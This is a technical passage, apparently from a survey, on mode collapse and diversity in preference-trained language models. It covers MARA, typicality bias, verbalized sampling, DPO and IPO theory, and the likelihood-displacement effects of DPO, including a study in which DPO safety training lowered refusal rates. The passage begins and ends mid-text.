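|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

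The distinct-answer measure estimates how many meaningfully different replies the ten samples contain. MARA with the forward KL averaged 4.62, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the base model. Each average has a standard error of about 0.25, so MARA's lead over either model is a little under two standard errors of the difference, if we treat the models' scores as independent. Because all the models answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison might separate them more clearly. MARA with the reverse KL averaged 4.14, and its lead over GRPO and the base model is well within the noise.

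There was also very little collapse to repair, since GRPO lowered the number of distinct answers by only 0.05. The test is therefore better evidence of whether MARA can add variety than of whether it can restore what ordinary training removes. Semantic diversity, the average distance between numerical representations of the answers' meanings, did fall during ordinary training, from 0.220 to about 0.193, and MARA did not restore it.

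GX-Chen and colleagues write on their project page that MARA improves diversity "with no loss in quality, exactly as the theory predicts". The claim of no loss in quality fits the creative task. MARA's training reward was slightly lower than RLOO's, but the second reward model scored MARA's answers higher than those of both rivals.

The second half is overstated. The proof that the target becomes flat applies only to the reverse KL, but the best results came from the forward KL. Under a forward KL penalty, the adjusted reward still favours rare good answers, but the reference probabilities no longer cancel. The derivation therefore may not explain why the best version performed better.

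### Molecule design

The last test uses chemical language models, which write molecules as strings of characters. Variety is directly useful here because chemists want many candidates and evaluating each one is expensive. GX-Chen and colleagues started from REINVENT, a standard algorithm that raises a reward while keeping the model close to a pretrained one, and replaced its rewards with MARA's.

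The reward is the product of four scores and ranges from 0 to 1. The scores measure how well the molecule binds to a certain protein in a simulation, how much it resembles known drugs, whether it has fewer than four hydrogen-bond donors, and whether software can find a way to synthesize it. In a stricter version of the task, every step of the synthesis must be an amide coupling, one of the most common reactions in the pharmaceutical industry. Each run could evaluate up to 10,000 molecules.

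Yield is the number of different molecules above a reward threshold. The number of circles measures structural variety and is roughly how many of these molecules one can pick with no two alike in structure. The averages are over five runs.

| Task and threshold | Yield, REINVENT | Yield, MARA | Circles, REINVENT | Circles, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 67 | 59 |
| Standard, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 7 | 6 |
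| Amide only, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 35 | 36 |
| Amide only, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 8 | 8 |

MARA found about 4% more molecules at the lower threshold and 11–12% more at the higher one. It also reached its first 100 molecules above 0.85 with about 10% fewer evaluations. Some of the yield gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, at the higher threshold on the standard task, the gain was 182 molecules and the standard deviation of REINVENT's yield was 407.

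MARA's advantage also depends on σ, a setting that multiplies the reward in REINVENT and so works like 1/β. The table shows results for σ = 128. At σ = 256, MARA had the lower yield in three of the four comparisons, and at σ = 512 it had the higher yield in all four. When each algorithm uses its best σ, MARA has the higher yield in three comparisons and the lower yield in the fourth, with 1,404 molecules against 1,488.

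Structural variety did not clearly increase at any of these settings. MARA is easy to add to an existing algorithm because it needs no outside measure of how similar two outputs are. Without such a measure, however, it gives two molecules that differ by a single atom the same combined probability as two with nothing in common, so a run can raise its yield by generating close variants of molecules it has already found.

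## When raters prefer familiar wording

The ratio rule holds only for answers with exactly equal rewards, which human raters seldom produce. If raters slightly prefer familiar wording, the more familiar of two equally good answers gets a slightly higher reward, and a small β turns that into a large difference in probability.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call raters' preference for familiar wording "typicality bias" and argue that it is a basic cause of mode collapse. They draw on psychological findings that people like things they have met before, trust text that is easy to read, and examine a statement less critically when it fits what they already believe. They measure a text's familiarity by its log-probability under a base model (one that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned).

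### The reference model raised to a power

Suppose the learned reward is the true quality of an output plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

The number α measures the strength of the bias. Zhang and colleagues also include a noise term for each prompt, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. In the target distribution, the familiarity bonus becomes exp(α log π_ref(y)/β), which equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref(y) already in the formula gives

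π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Without the bias, the exponent on the reference model is 1. Any positive α raises it above 1, so common answers gain probability relative to rare ones of the same quality.

Suppose two jokes about coffee are equally funny, but the first is three times as likely as the second under the reference model. With α = 0.5, the first joke's reward is higher by 0.5 × log 3 ≈ 0.55, so 63% of raters prefer it. With β = 0.1, the exponent on the reference odds is 1 + 0.5/0.1 = 6, so the odds become 3⁶ = 729 to 1. The second joke's share of the pair's probability falls from 25% to 0.14%.

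This resembles lowering the sampling temperature T, a setting that raises probabilities to the power 1/T before sampling. Programs normally apply temperature to one token at a time, whereas the bias acts on whole outputs. As β goes to zero, the target for equally good answers concentrates on the most likely one instead of approaching the reference model's mix.

The KL penalty in the objective adds a bonus for likely text and a bonus for entropy, each with weight β. Typicality bias raises the weight on likely text to α + β and leaves the weight on entropy unchanged.

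### Would a larger β remove the effect?

A larger β brings the exponent closer to 1, but no finite β brings it all the way. It also weakens the influence of true quality. For a rarer answer to become as likely as a commoner one, its true quality must be higher by

(α + β) · log(π_ref(common)/π_ref(rare))

The table applies both formulas to reference odds of 3 to 1, with α = 0.5.

| β | Exponent | Odds at equal quality | Quality lead the rarer answer needs | Lead needed without the bias |
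|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 5.2 to 1 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 729 to 1 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 2 × 10²⁴ to 1 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

Raising β to 1 removes most of the sharpening between equally good jokes, but it makes it harder for a better, less common joke to overtake a more common one. Without the bias, a small enough β lets any answer with the higher reward overtake, however rare it is. But with α = 0.5, an answer that is a million times rarer needs a quality lead of at least 6.9, however low β is.

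If developers knew α, they could subtract α log π_ref(y) from the reward and restore the exponent to 1 without changing β. So both the estimate of α and what it measures matter.

### Estimating α

Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. For each response, they computed the average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model that uses the difference between the two responses' averages to predict which response got the higher helpfulness rating.

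| Pairs | α with Llama 3.1 | α with GLM 4.5 | Odds favouring the more typical response, per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1.42–1.47 |
| 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 0.49 | 1.80–1.83 |

The standard errors are 0.05 to 0.07, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among the matched pairs, moving from one standard deviation less typical to one standard deviation more typical raised a response's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points.

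A second test covered four more preference datasets and five smaller base models. The team drew 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often the base model assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the other response. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. The paper puts the excess at 4 to 12 points, but its lowest rates are less than 3 points above chance. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points. The test also didn't control for correctness.

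Some of these labels also don't come from people. GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback labels, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) notes that GPT-4 is known to favour its own kind of output. If GPT-4's labels favour likely text, that isn't evidence for an explanation based on human psychology.

### Per token or per answer?

The formula for the target uses the log-probability of the whole output, but the regression used the average per token. For an output of n tokens, the average is the total divided by n, so the regression gives an exponent of 1 + α/(βn). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, reference odds of 3 to 1 become about 1,600 to 1 for one-token answers, 5.6 to 1 for ten-token answers and 3.2 to 1 for hundred-token answers. The estimates of α therefore don't support an exponent near 6 for outputs longer than a word or two.

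Applying the estimate to whole outputs would also give absurd predictions about raters. An answer with 100 extra tokens, at an average log-probability of −0.5, would lose 28.5 points of reward, so raters would choose it over the shorter answer about once in two trillion comparisons.

The bias can still narrow the distribution of long outputs. Suppose two kinds of story are equally likely under the reference model, but the wording of one is more predictable by one standard deviation of the differences in HelpSteer. Raters favour that kind by odds of 1.42 to 1. Its odds under the target distribution are 1.42¹⁰, or about 33 to 1, at β = 0.1, but only 1.42 to 1 at β = 1. On this reading, a larger β removes most of the effect.

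Group Relative Policy Optimization can bring back the concentration on familiar wording. If the sampled answers are equally good and differ only in familiarity, dividing their rewards by the group's standard deviation turns a gap of one standard deviation into 1, however small the familiarity weight α was. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the more familiar answer over the less familiar one by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. Noise and real differences in quality would make the multiplier smaller.

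### What the correlation says about raters

Of two responses rated equally correct, one may be clear and the other rambling. A base model is likely to give the clear one a higher probability per token. If raters chose it for its clarity, the estimate of α would be positive even though familiarity itself had no influence on them.

The adjusted regression gives some evidence that likelihood partly tracks quality. Its α is smaller, but its odds per standard deviation are larger, which implies that likelihoods differ about twice as much across all pairs as across the matched ones. Responses that differ in correctness therefore seem to differ more in likelihood too.

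Length could also confound the HelpSteer regressions, which don't control for it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest link between length and human preference, and average log-probability per token can also vary with length.

Researchers could separate the effect of familiarity from that of quality by showing raters certain phrases beforehand and testing whether they then prefer answers that contain them. This would make the answers more familiar without changing their text.

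The target distribution is the same whether raters prefer likely text for its clarity or its familiarity, because a reward model that accurately predicts their choices will reward that text either way. Zhang and colleagues are right that a perfect reward model would not remove the effect, and Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) repeat the point in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The reason does matter for a correction, since subtracting α log π_ref would remove a bias if raters were responding to familiarity but would penalize good writing if they were responding to clarity.

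### How much collapse does it explain?

The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Verbalized Sampling* still calls typicality bias a "fundamental, pervasive data-level driver" of mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this directly by training one model on preferences with the bias and another on preferences without it, then comparing the diversity of their outputs. Their measurements across training stages also show a large loss of diversity before preference training began.

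Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a collapse that probably involved no preference comparisons. They asked models to draw one answer at a time from a distribution stated in the prompt, such as 70% A and 30% B. They measured the error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, the average error rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 in the instruction-tuned one. People who write demonstrations may also favour familiar text, but the formula does not describe that cause.

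Collapse is not universal either. Skobelev and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers to the same prompt are to each other, compared with how similar people's answers are to each other. On three social surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did.

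### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for several responses in one reply, each with a stated probability, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In a variant, the user asks for responses that each have a probability below 0.10. Lower limits produced more diverse responses.

The argument starts from a fully collapsed model, which always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If a user asks for a joke, the model always returns the most typical one. If the user asks for five jokes, it always returns the same list, and picking from the list at random gives each joke a probability of 20%. If the model also gives a probability for each joke and the user picks according to those probabilities, the distribution of picked jokes can match the reference distribution exactly.

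The proof assumes that the stated probabilities are correct, so it shows only that a match is possible. The formula for the target gives no reason to expect them to be correct, because a request for a list with probabilities is a separate prompt with its own reference distribution and rewards.

Some of the benefit comes simply from putting several answers in one reply. A model that writes five jokes together can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, much as Christiano's deterministic problem-solver does better when it remembers its first attempt. Comparing verbalized sampling with a plain request for a list separates the two effects. The next table gives an automatic diversity score, in percent and averaged over models, and human ratings from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

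| Task | Score: one at a time | Score: plain list | Score: verbalized | Human: one at a time | Human: plain list | Human: verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high on the automatic measure as asking for one response at a time. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, achieved 59% to 89% of that gain. In the human ratings, the plain list also accounted for most of the gain for jokes, but for poems and stories most of it came from asking for probabilities.

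On 40 questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state", 100 direct responses covered 10% of the known answers on average. Plain lists covered 64% and verbalized sampling 67%. With both methods, the share of correct responses fell from 100% to 96%. The team also used each method to write 1,000 math problems and fine-tuned small models on them. The models' average accuracy on three math benchmarks was 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

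Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The standard prompt made smaller models write worse, but versions that had the model reason first or continue over several turns avoided most of the decline.

### Independent tests

Later studies mostly confirm that verbalized sampling adds variety. Some of their results differ from the original paper's on how much the method reduces quality or how much the probabilities contribute.

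*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers allowed, adding probabilities to that prompt raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. The original verbalized sampling prompt did worse than the plain request on both models, with coverage of 89.3% for Llama and 77.6% for GPT-4o.

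*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tested three models on four datasets and measured novelty and diversity by the distance between the texts' numerical representations. Verbalized sampling had the highest novelty in every comparison and the highest diversity in several, usually with the lowest quality. A user who is brainstorming may accept the lower quality, but the result is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' claim that the method can add diversity without harming quality.

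Asking a model for a distribution looks more useful for estimating that distribution. In the airport study by Huang and colleagues, 300 separate requests, each asking for one destination, all returned Chicago O'Hare at a temperature of 0.2. A single request for a distribution at the same temperature returned 35 destinations, with an effective number of about 16. The distribution was more varied but not necessarily more accurate, since different models gave very different distributions.

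Two studies compared the stated distributions with human data. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing people with models, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the distribution of people's answers. On text experiments, the median divergence from the human answers was 0.11 when the model stated a distribution and 0.29 when the distribution was estimated from ten repeated samples. Some of that gap must be sampling noise, because ten samples give only a rough estimate of a distribution.

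Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys. Asking it to play 100 different respondents and pooling the answers gave a total variation distance of 0.46 from the survey results. Asking it once for the whole distribution gave 0.22, and verbalized sampling did about equally well. In their artificial tasks, the error fell from about 0.5 to 0.03, but the prompt stated the distribution, so the model only had to repeat it. A list of examples without probabilities also reached 0.03.

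## Direct preference optimization: the same target without a reward model

The procedure behind InstructGPT first fits a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning, which needs new samples from the policy throughout training. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train the policy on pairs of answers with a simple loss and no reward model. With unlimited data, direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same target distribution as the earlier procedure, so it concentrates probability in the same way. With finite data, the optimum can stop depending on β, and the loss doesn't determine how much probability goes to outputs outside the data.

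### Turning the optimal policy into a loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the target, π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The unknown Z drops out in the next step, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same in both. Now replace π* with the policy π that we want to train. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the difference in rewards is βΔ, where

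Δ = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

The margin Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of w over l. The Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers w is 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), and the DPO loss on the pair is minus the logarithm of that probability:

L = log(1 + exp(−βΔ))

Computing the loss for a pair requires only the log-probabilities of the two answers under the policy and the reference model. Training minimizes the average loss over a fixed set of pairs, so the policy doesn't have to generate text during training.

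Suppose the reference model gives coffee and tea equal probability, and training has moved the policy to 70–30 in favour of coffee. The margin Δ is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. With β = 0.1, βΔ is 0.085, so this policy implies that only 52% of people prefer coffee. A policy that implies 70% needs a margin of 8.5, or odds of about 4,800 to 1.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is −β/(1 + exp(βΔ)). Its size is β/2 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model agree, and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the policy already separates well have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

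### The same minimizer, the same concentration

Suppose a share p of people prefer answer a to answer b, and the dataset has unlimited labels for the pair. The average loss is lowest when the implied preference equals the real one, 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)) = p, which gives

Δ = log(p/(1 − p)) / β

Since log(p/(1 − p)) is the Bradley–Terry reward difference r(a) − r(b), the policy's log-odds between the two answers equal those of the target distribution. If the comparisons link all possible outputs, these log-odds determine every ratio of probabilities. The probabilities must also sum to 1, so the target is the only minimizer.

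Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the two methods agree under more general conditions. They agree because DPO minimizes the usual reward-model loss with the reward written as β log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be written in this form after adding a suitable constant for each prompt.

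DPO therefore amplifies majorities as much as the two-stage method does. Rafailov and colleagues want some amplification. They write that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. DPO achieves this only if the raters know better than the public. If the raters are also split 50–50, the required margin is zero and the model keeps the reference model's odds.

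### When every comparison goes one way

As p approaches 1, log(p/(1 − p)) grows without limit. Azar and colleagues point out that a unanimous preference therefore requires an infinite margin, so the optimal policy gives the rejected answer zero probability at every value of β. Increasing β doesn't help because the margin divided by β is still infinite.

Unanimous preferences are common in small datasets. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two answers. With three labels, all three favour the first answer 51% of the time. With one label per pair, as in many preference datasets, the recorded preference is always unanimous, and 20% of the time it favours the less popular answer. In those cases, a policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately would stop producing the answer that most people prefer.

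In principle the two-stage method has the same problem, since a reward model that fitted unanimous labels perfectly would need infinite reward differences. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits. Its rewards stay finite, and the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. However, a language model can't fit each pair separately, because all prompts share its parameters, and similar prompts with conflicting labels reduce the margin. How much this helps depends on the model and on how long training lasts.

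Developers can also stop training early, in which case β does affect the result, but through the speed of learning. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, makes this precise by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops once the derivative of the loss falls below some tolerance t. Setting β/(1 + exp(βΔ)) equal to t gives a final margin of

Δ = log(β/t − 1) / β

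If β is below 2t, the derivative is too small from the start and the policy barely moves. As β increases past 2t, the margin rises to a peak near β = 4.6t and then falls. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the HelpSteer3 preference data with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence from the reference model reached 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. The smallest values of β left the model almost unchanged.

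The results match the predicted shape, although he estimated t from the same runs. Adaptive optimizers hide part of the effect because they rescale the gradient, and retuning the learning rate can compensate for some of it. Seeing less concentration after lowering β in DPO therefore doesn't disprove the target formula. Lowering β moves the optimum further away, but it also shrinks the gradients, so the policy moves more slowly.

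### Identity preference optimization

Azar and colleagues trace the infinite margin to the use of log-odds. They define a family of objectives that apply an increasing function to the probability that an answer is preferred to an opponent. The answer's reward is the average of the result over opponents drawn from the distribution that supplied the answers in the data. If the function is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for DPO and the two-stage method. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the preference probability itself, so the reward is the answer's win rate, W(y), which can't exceed 1.

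The target has the familiar form, π_ref(y) · exp(W(y)/β) / Z. Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, and the data contain both answers equally often. Coffee faces tea half the time and wins 70% of those comparisons. It faces itself the other half, which counts as a 50% chance of winning, so its win rate is 0.6. Tea's is 0.4. With β = 0.1, the log-odds rise by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and the odds grow by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. If everyone prefers coffee, the win rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and the factor is e⁵ ≈ 148. For any two answers, the log-odds rise by

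Δ = (p − 1/2) / β

To train toward this margin without a reward model, IPO minimizes a squared error. On a pair with one recorded winner, the loss is

(Δ − 1/(2β))²

If a share p of the labels favour a, the average loss is p(Δ − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p)(Δ + 1/(2β))², where Δ is now the margin of a over b. This is smallest at Δ = (2p − 1)/(2β) = (p − 1/2)/β, as required. Unlike the DPO loss, the IPO loss rises again if the margin grows too large. Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimum when the data cover the same outputs as the reference model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) adds that IPO doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption, and that in an artificial choice problem DPO was prone to overfitting, while IPO could avoid it.

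The table shows how much each method multiplies the odds of the preferred answer.

| Share who prefer it | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 4,800 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| 90% | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 55 | 243 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 | 98,000 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 | no limit |

Comparing DPO and IPO at the same β exaggerates their difference when preferences are divided. Near an even split, log(p/(1 − p)) is about 4(p − 1/2), so IPO at β = 0.1 behaves like DPO at β = 0.4. When p is 70%, a developer could get most of IPO's moderating effect by raising β in DPO. But DPO does not limit the effect of a unanimous preference at any β.

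IPO can also concentrate probability. At β = 0.01, a 70% preference multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e²⁰, or about 500 million. IPO's target can still be far off when a pair has only one label. If 51% of people prefer the first answer and the dataset records one vote for it, the target at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 148 instead of 1.1.

With more than two answers, IPO's target depends on which answers the dataset contains. Suppose 90% of the answers in the data are "seawater", which everybody rejects, and coffee and tea make up 5% each. Both drinks now win nearly all their comparisons, with win rates of 0.96 and 0.94. At β = 0.1, the odds of coffee over tea grow by a factor of only 1.2. Bad alternatives in the data bring the rewards of the good answers closer together, which preserves variety among them. In DPO's target, adding seawater doesn't change the odds of coffee over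 tea.

### What the comparisons leave open

A preference dataset compares only a few of the vast number of possible answers to each prompt. Suppose the reference model suggests coffee 40% of the time, tea 40% and cola 20%, and the data compare only coffee and tea, with coffee preferred 70% of the time. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy makes coffee about 4,800 times as likely as tea. A policy that gives coffee 80%, tea 0.02% and cola 20% has this ratio, and so does one that gives coffee 1%, tea 0.0002% and cola 99%, so both have the same loss.

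Under the penalized objective, the choice between the two policies depends on cola's reward, but the DPO data contain no information about it. The second policy is optimal only if cola's reward is 0.53 higher than coffee's, which means that 63% of people would choose cola over coffee. When β is small, a modest unsupported difference in reward is enough to move nearly all the probability to an output that no rater has judged.

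Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination and trace it to an incomplete penalty. With u = βΔ, the average DPO loss on a pair equals

½ log(1 + exp(u)) + ½ log(1 + exp(−u)) − (p − ½) · u

Only the last term depends on people's preferences. The first two are smallest at u = 0, so they pull the pair's odds back toward their value under the reference model. These two terms don't require labels, so one could apply them to any pair of outputs, including cola and coffee. Standard DPO applies them only to the labelled pairs, which leaves cola's probability unconstrained.

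Guo and colleagues prove that applying these terms to all pairs removes the freedom, if an optimum exists. The probabilities of all unlabelled outputs then change by the same factor, so these outputs keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. The factor is larger for outputs that are preferred in the data and smaller for those that are rejected.

Computing the full penalty would require evaluating every possible output. Their method instead treats all unlabelled outputs as one combined output, whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled ones. The approximate penalty still accounts for probability that moves from labelled to unlabelled outputs, but it no longer constrains the relative probabilities of the unlabelled outputs. In their experiments, the method performed as well as DPO or better. It also handled 100 bad answers for every good one when the feedback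 marked single answers as good or bad.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO's loss, too, controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair, but not how far either probability drifts from the reference model.

### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Since many policies have the same loss, the training process determines which one the model reaches. Several teams found that the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers often fall during DPO. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked responses similar to the two answers in a pair, and none of them became more likely during DPO. They explained where the probability had gone using the way language models compute probabilities.

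A model gives each possible next token a score, and the softmax function exponentiates and rescales these scores into probabilities. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability reduces that token's score and raises each of the others in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely of the others gains the most. The table shows one large step (of size 1) on a choice between four tokens.

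| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% | 88.5% |
| B | 7% | 3.2% | 8.2% |
| C | 2% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D removes less than 1 percentage point from D itself, but B loses more than half of its probability, and A collects nearly all the probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple model that the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely remaining token always gains. They add that squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is already peaked or when the rejected token is already unlikely. Pushing down the common token A instead raises the probability of all the others.

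Here A gains on B because it was already common, regardless of its quality, whereas in the target formula A could gain on B only through a higher reward. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may explain why models repeat phrases after long DPO training.

They also use it to explain why DPO often works better on-policy, with answers the model has just generated. Off-policy pairs come from other models or from people, so the rejected answer is often one the model would hardly ever write, and lowering its probability squeezes the other answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that process images and text. It attributes the pattern to "easy negatives", rejected answers that are already implausible and whose gradients can remain large and noisy even when the loss is small.

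The four-token example leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred answer. If both answers are single tokens and each token's score can change independently, the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly for every other token. Only the scores of the two answers change, and the preferred token must gain probability. The cancellation fails in real models for two reasons. Long answers soon diverge, so the two pushes act on different next-token predictions. The scores also can't change independently, because the model computes them from shared parameters.

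### How "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of shared parameters. They define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred answers while the preference loss also falls. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

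A language model represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of this embedding with the token's vector. Training the model to prefer token w to token l moves the hidden embedding in the direction of w's vector minus l's vector. Any token whose vector points in that direction gets a higher score, even if it never appears in the training data.

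In a simple example, each word's vector is a single number that measures how negative the word is: 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is −1, so training moves the hidden embedding in the −1 direction, toward "Yes". One unit of movement changes the scores by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, they end up at 68%, 3% and 29% after one unit and at 24%, 0.4% and 76% after two.

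Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. Their prompts asked the model whether it agreed with a statement and required a single-token answer. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows averages over ten such runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token, start → lowest | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
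| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

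When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly moved to other spellings of the preferred word, which a user would hardly notice. When they had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained probability. Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training examples or answers with many tokens. None of these can be the whole explanation, because the effect appeared with one prompt and one-token answers. The effect also appeared without the initial fine-tuning and when IPO replaced DPO.

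For longer answers, the hidden embeddings matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a score that sums the hidden embeddings over each answer, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each from a different part of the score's range. Preferred answers always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and they gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits between the texts and the similarity of their final embeddings, didn't predict the losses.

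### Safety training that reduced refusals

The same team then used DPO to try to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, the model generated two responses. An automatic judge labelled each one as a refusal or not, and a reward model broke ties. The refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on new prompts.

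Both models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. DPO then made one refusal less likely in order to favour a similar one, much as with "No" and "Never", and compliance became more likely.

This result shows a limit of on-policy data. The models had written both responses themselves, so squeezing should have been mild according to Ren and Sutherland's analysis. But answers from the same model also tend to resemble each other, which makes displacement worse. Developers need rejected answers that are likely enough that lowering their probability causes little squeezing, and different enough from the preferred answers to limit displacement.

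Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusal rates by training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Refusal rates then rose above their starting levels. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well. Adding a loss term that directly rewards raising the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, but increased refusal rates less.

They caution that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless there. Refusal is unusual because half of the possible meanings count as failures, and almost any large shift in probability away from refusals is harmful.

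### Later analyses and fixes

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate what a single small DPO step does to any model. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. The preferred answer loses probability when

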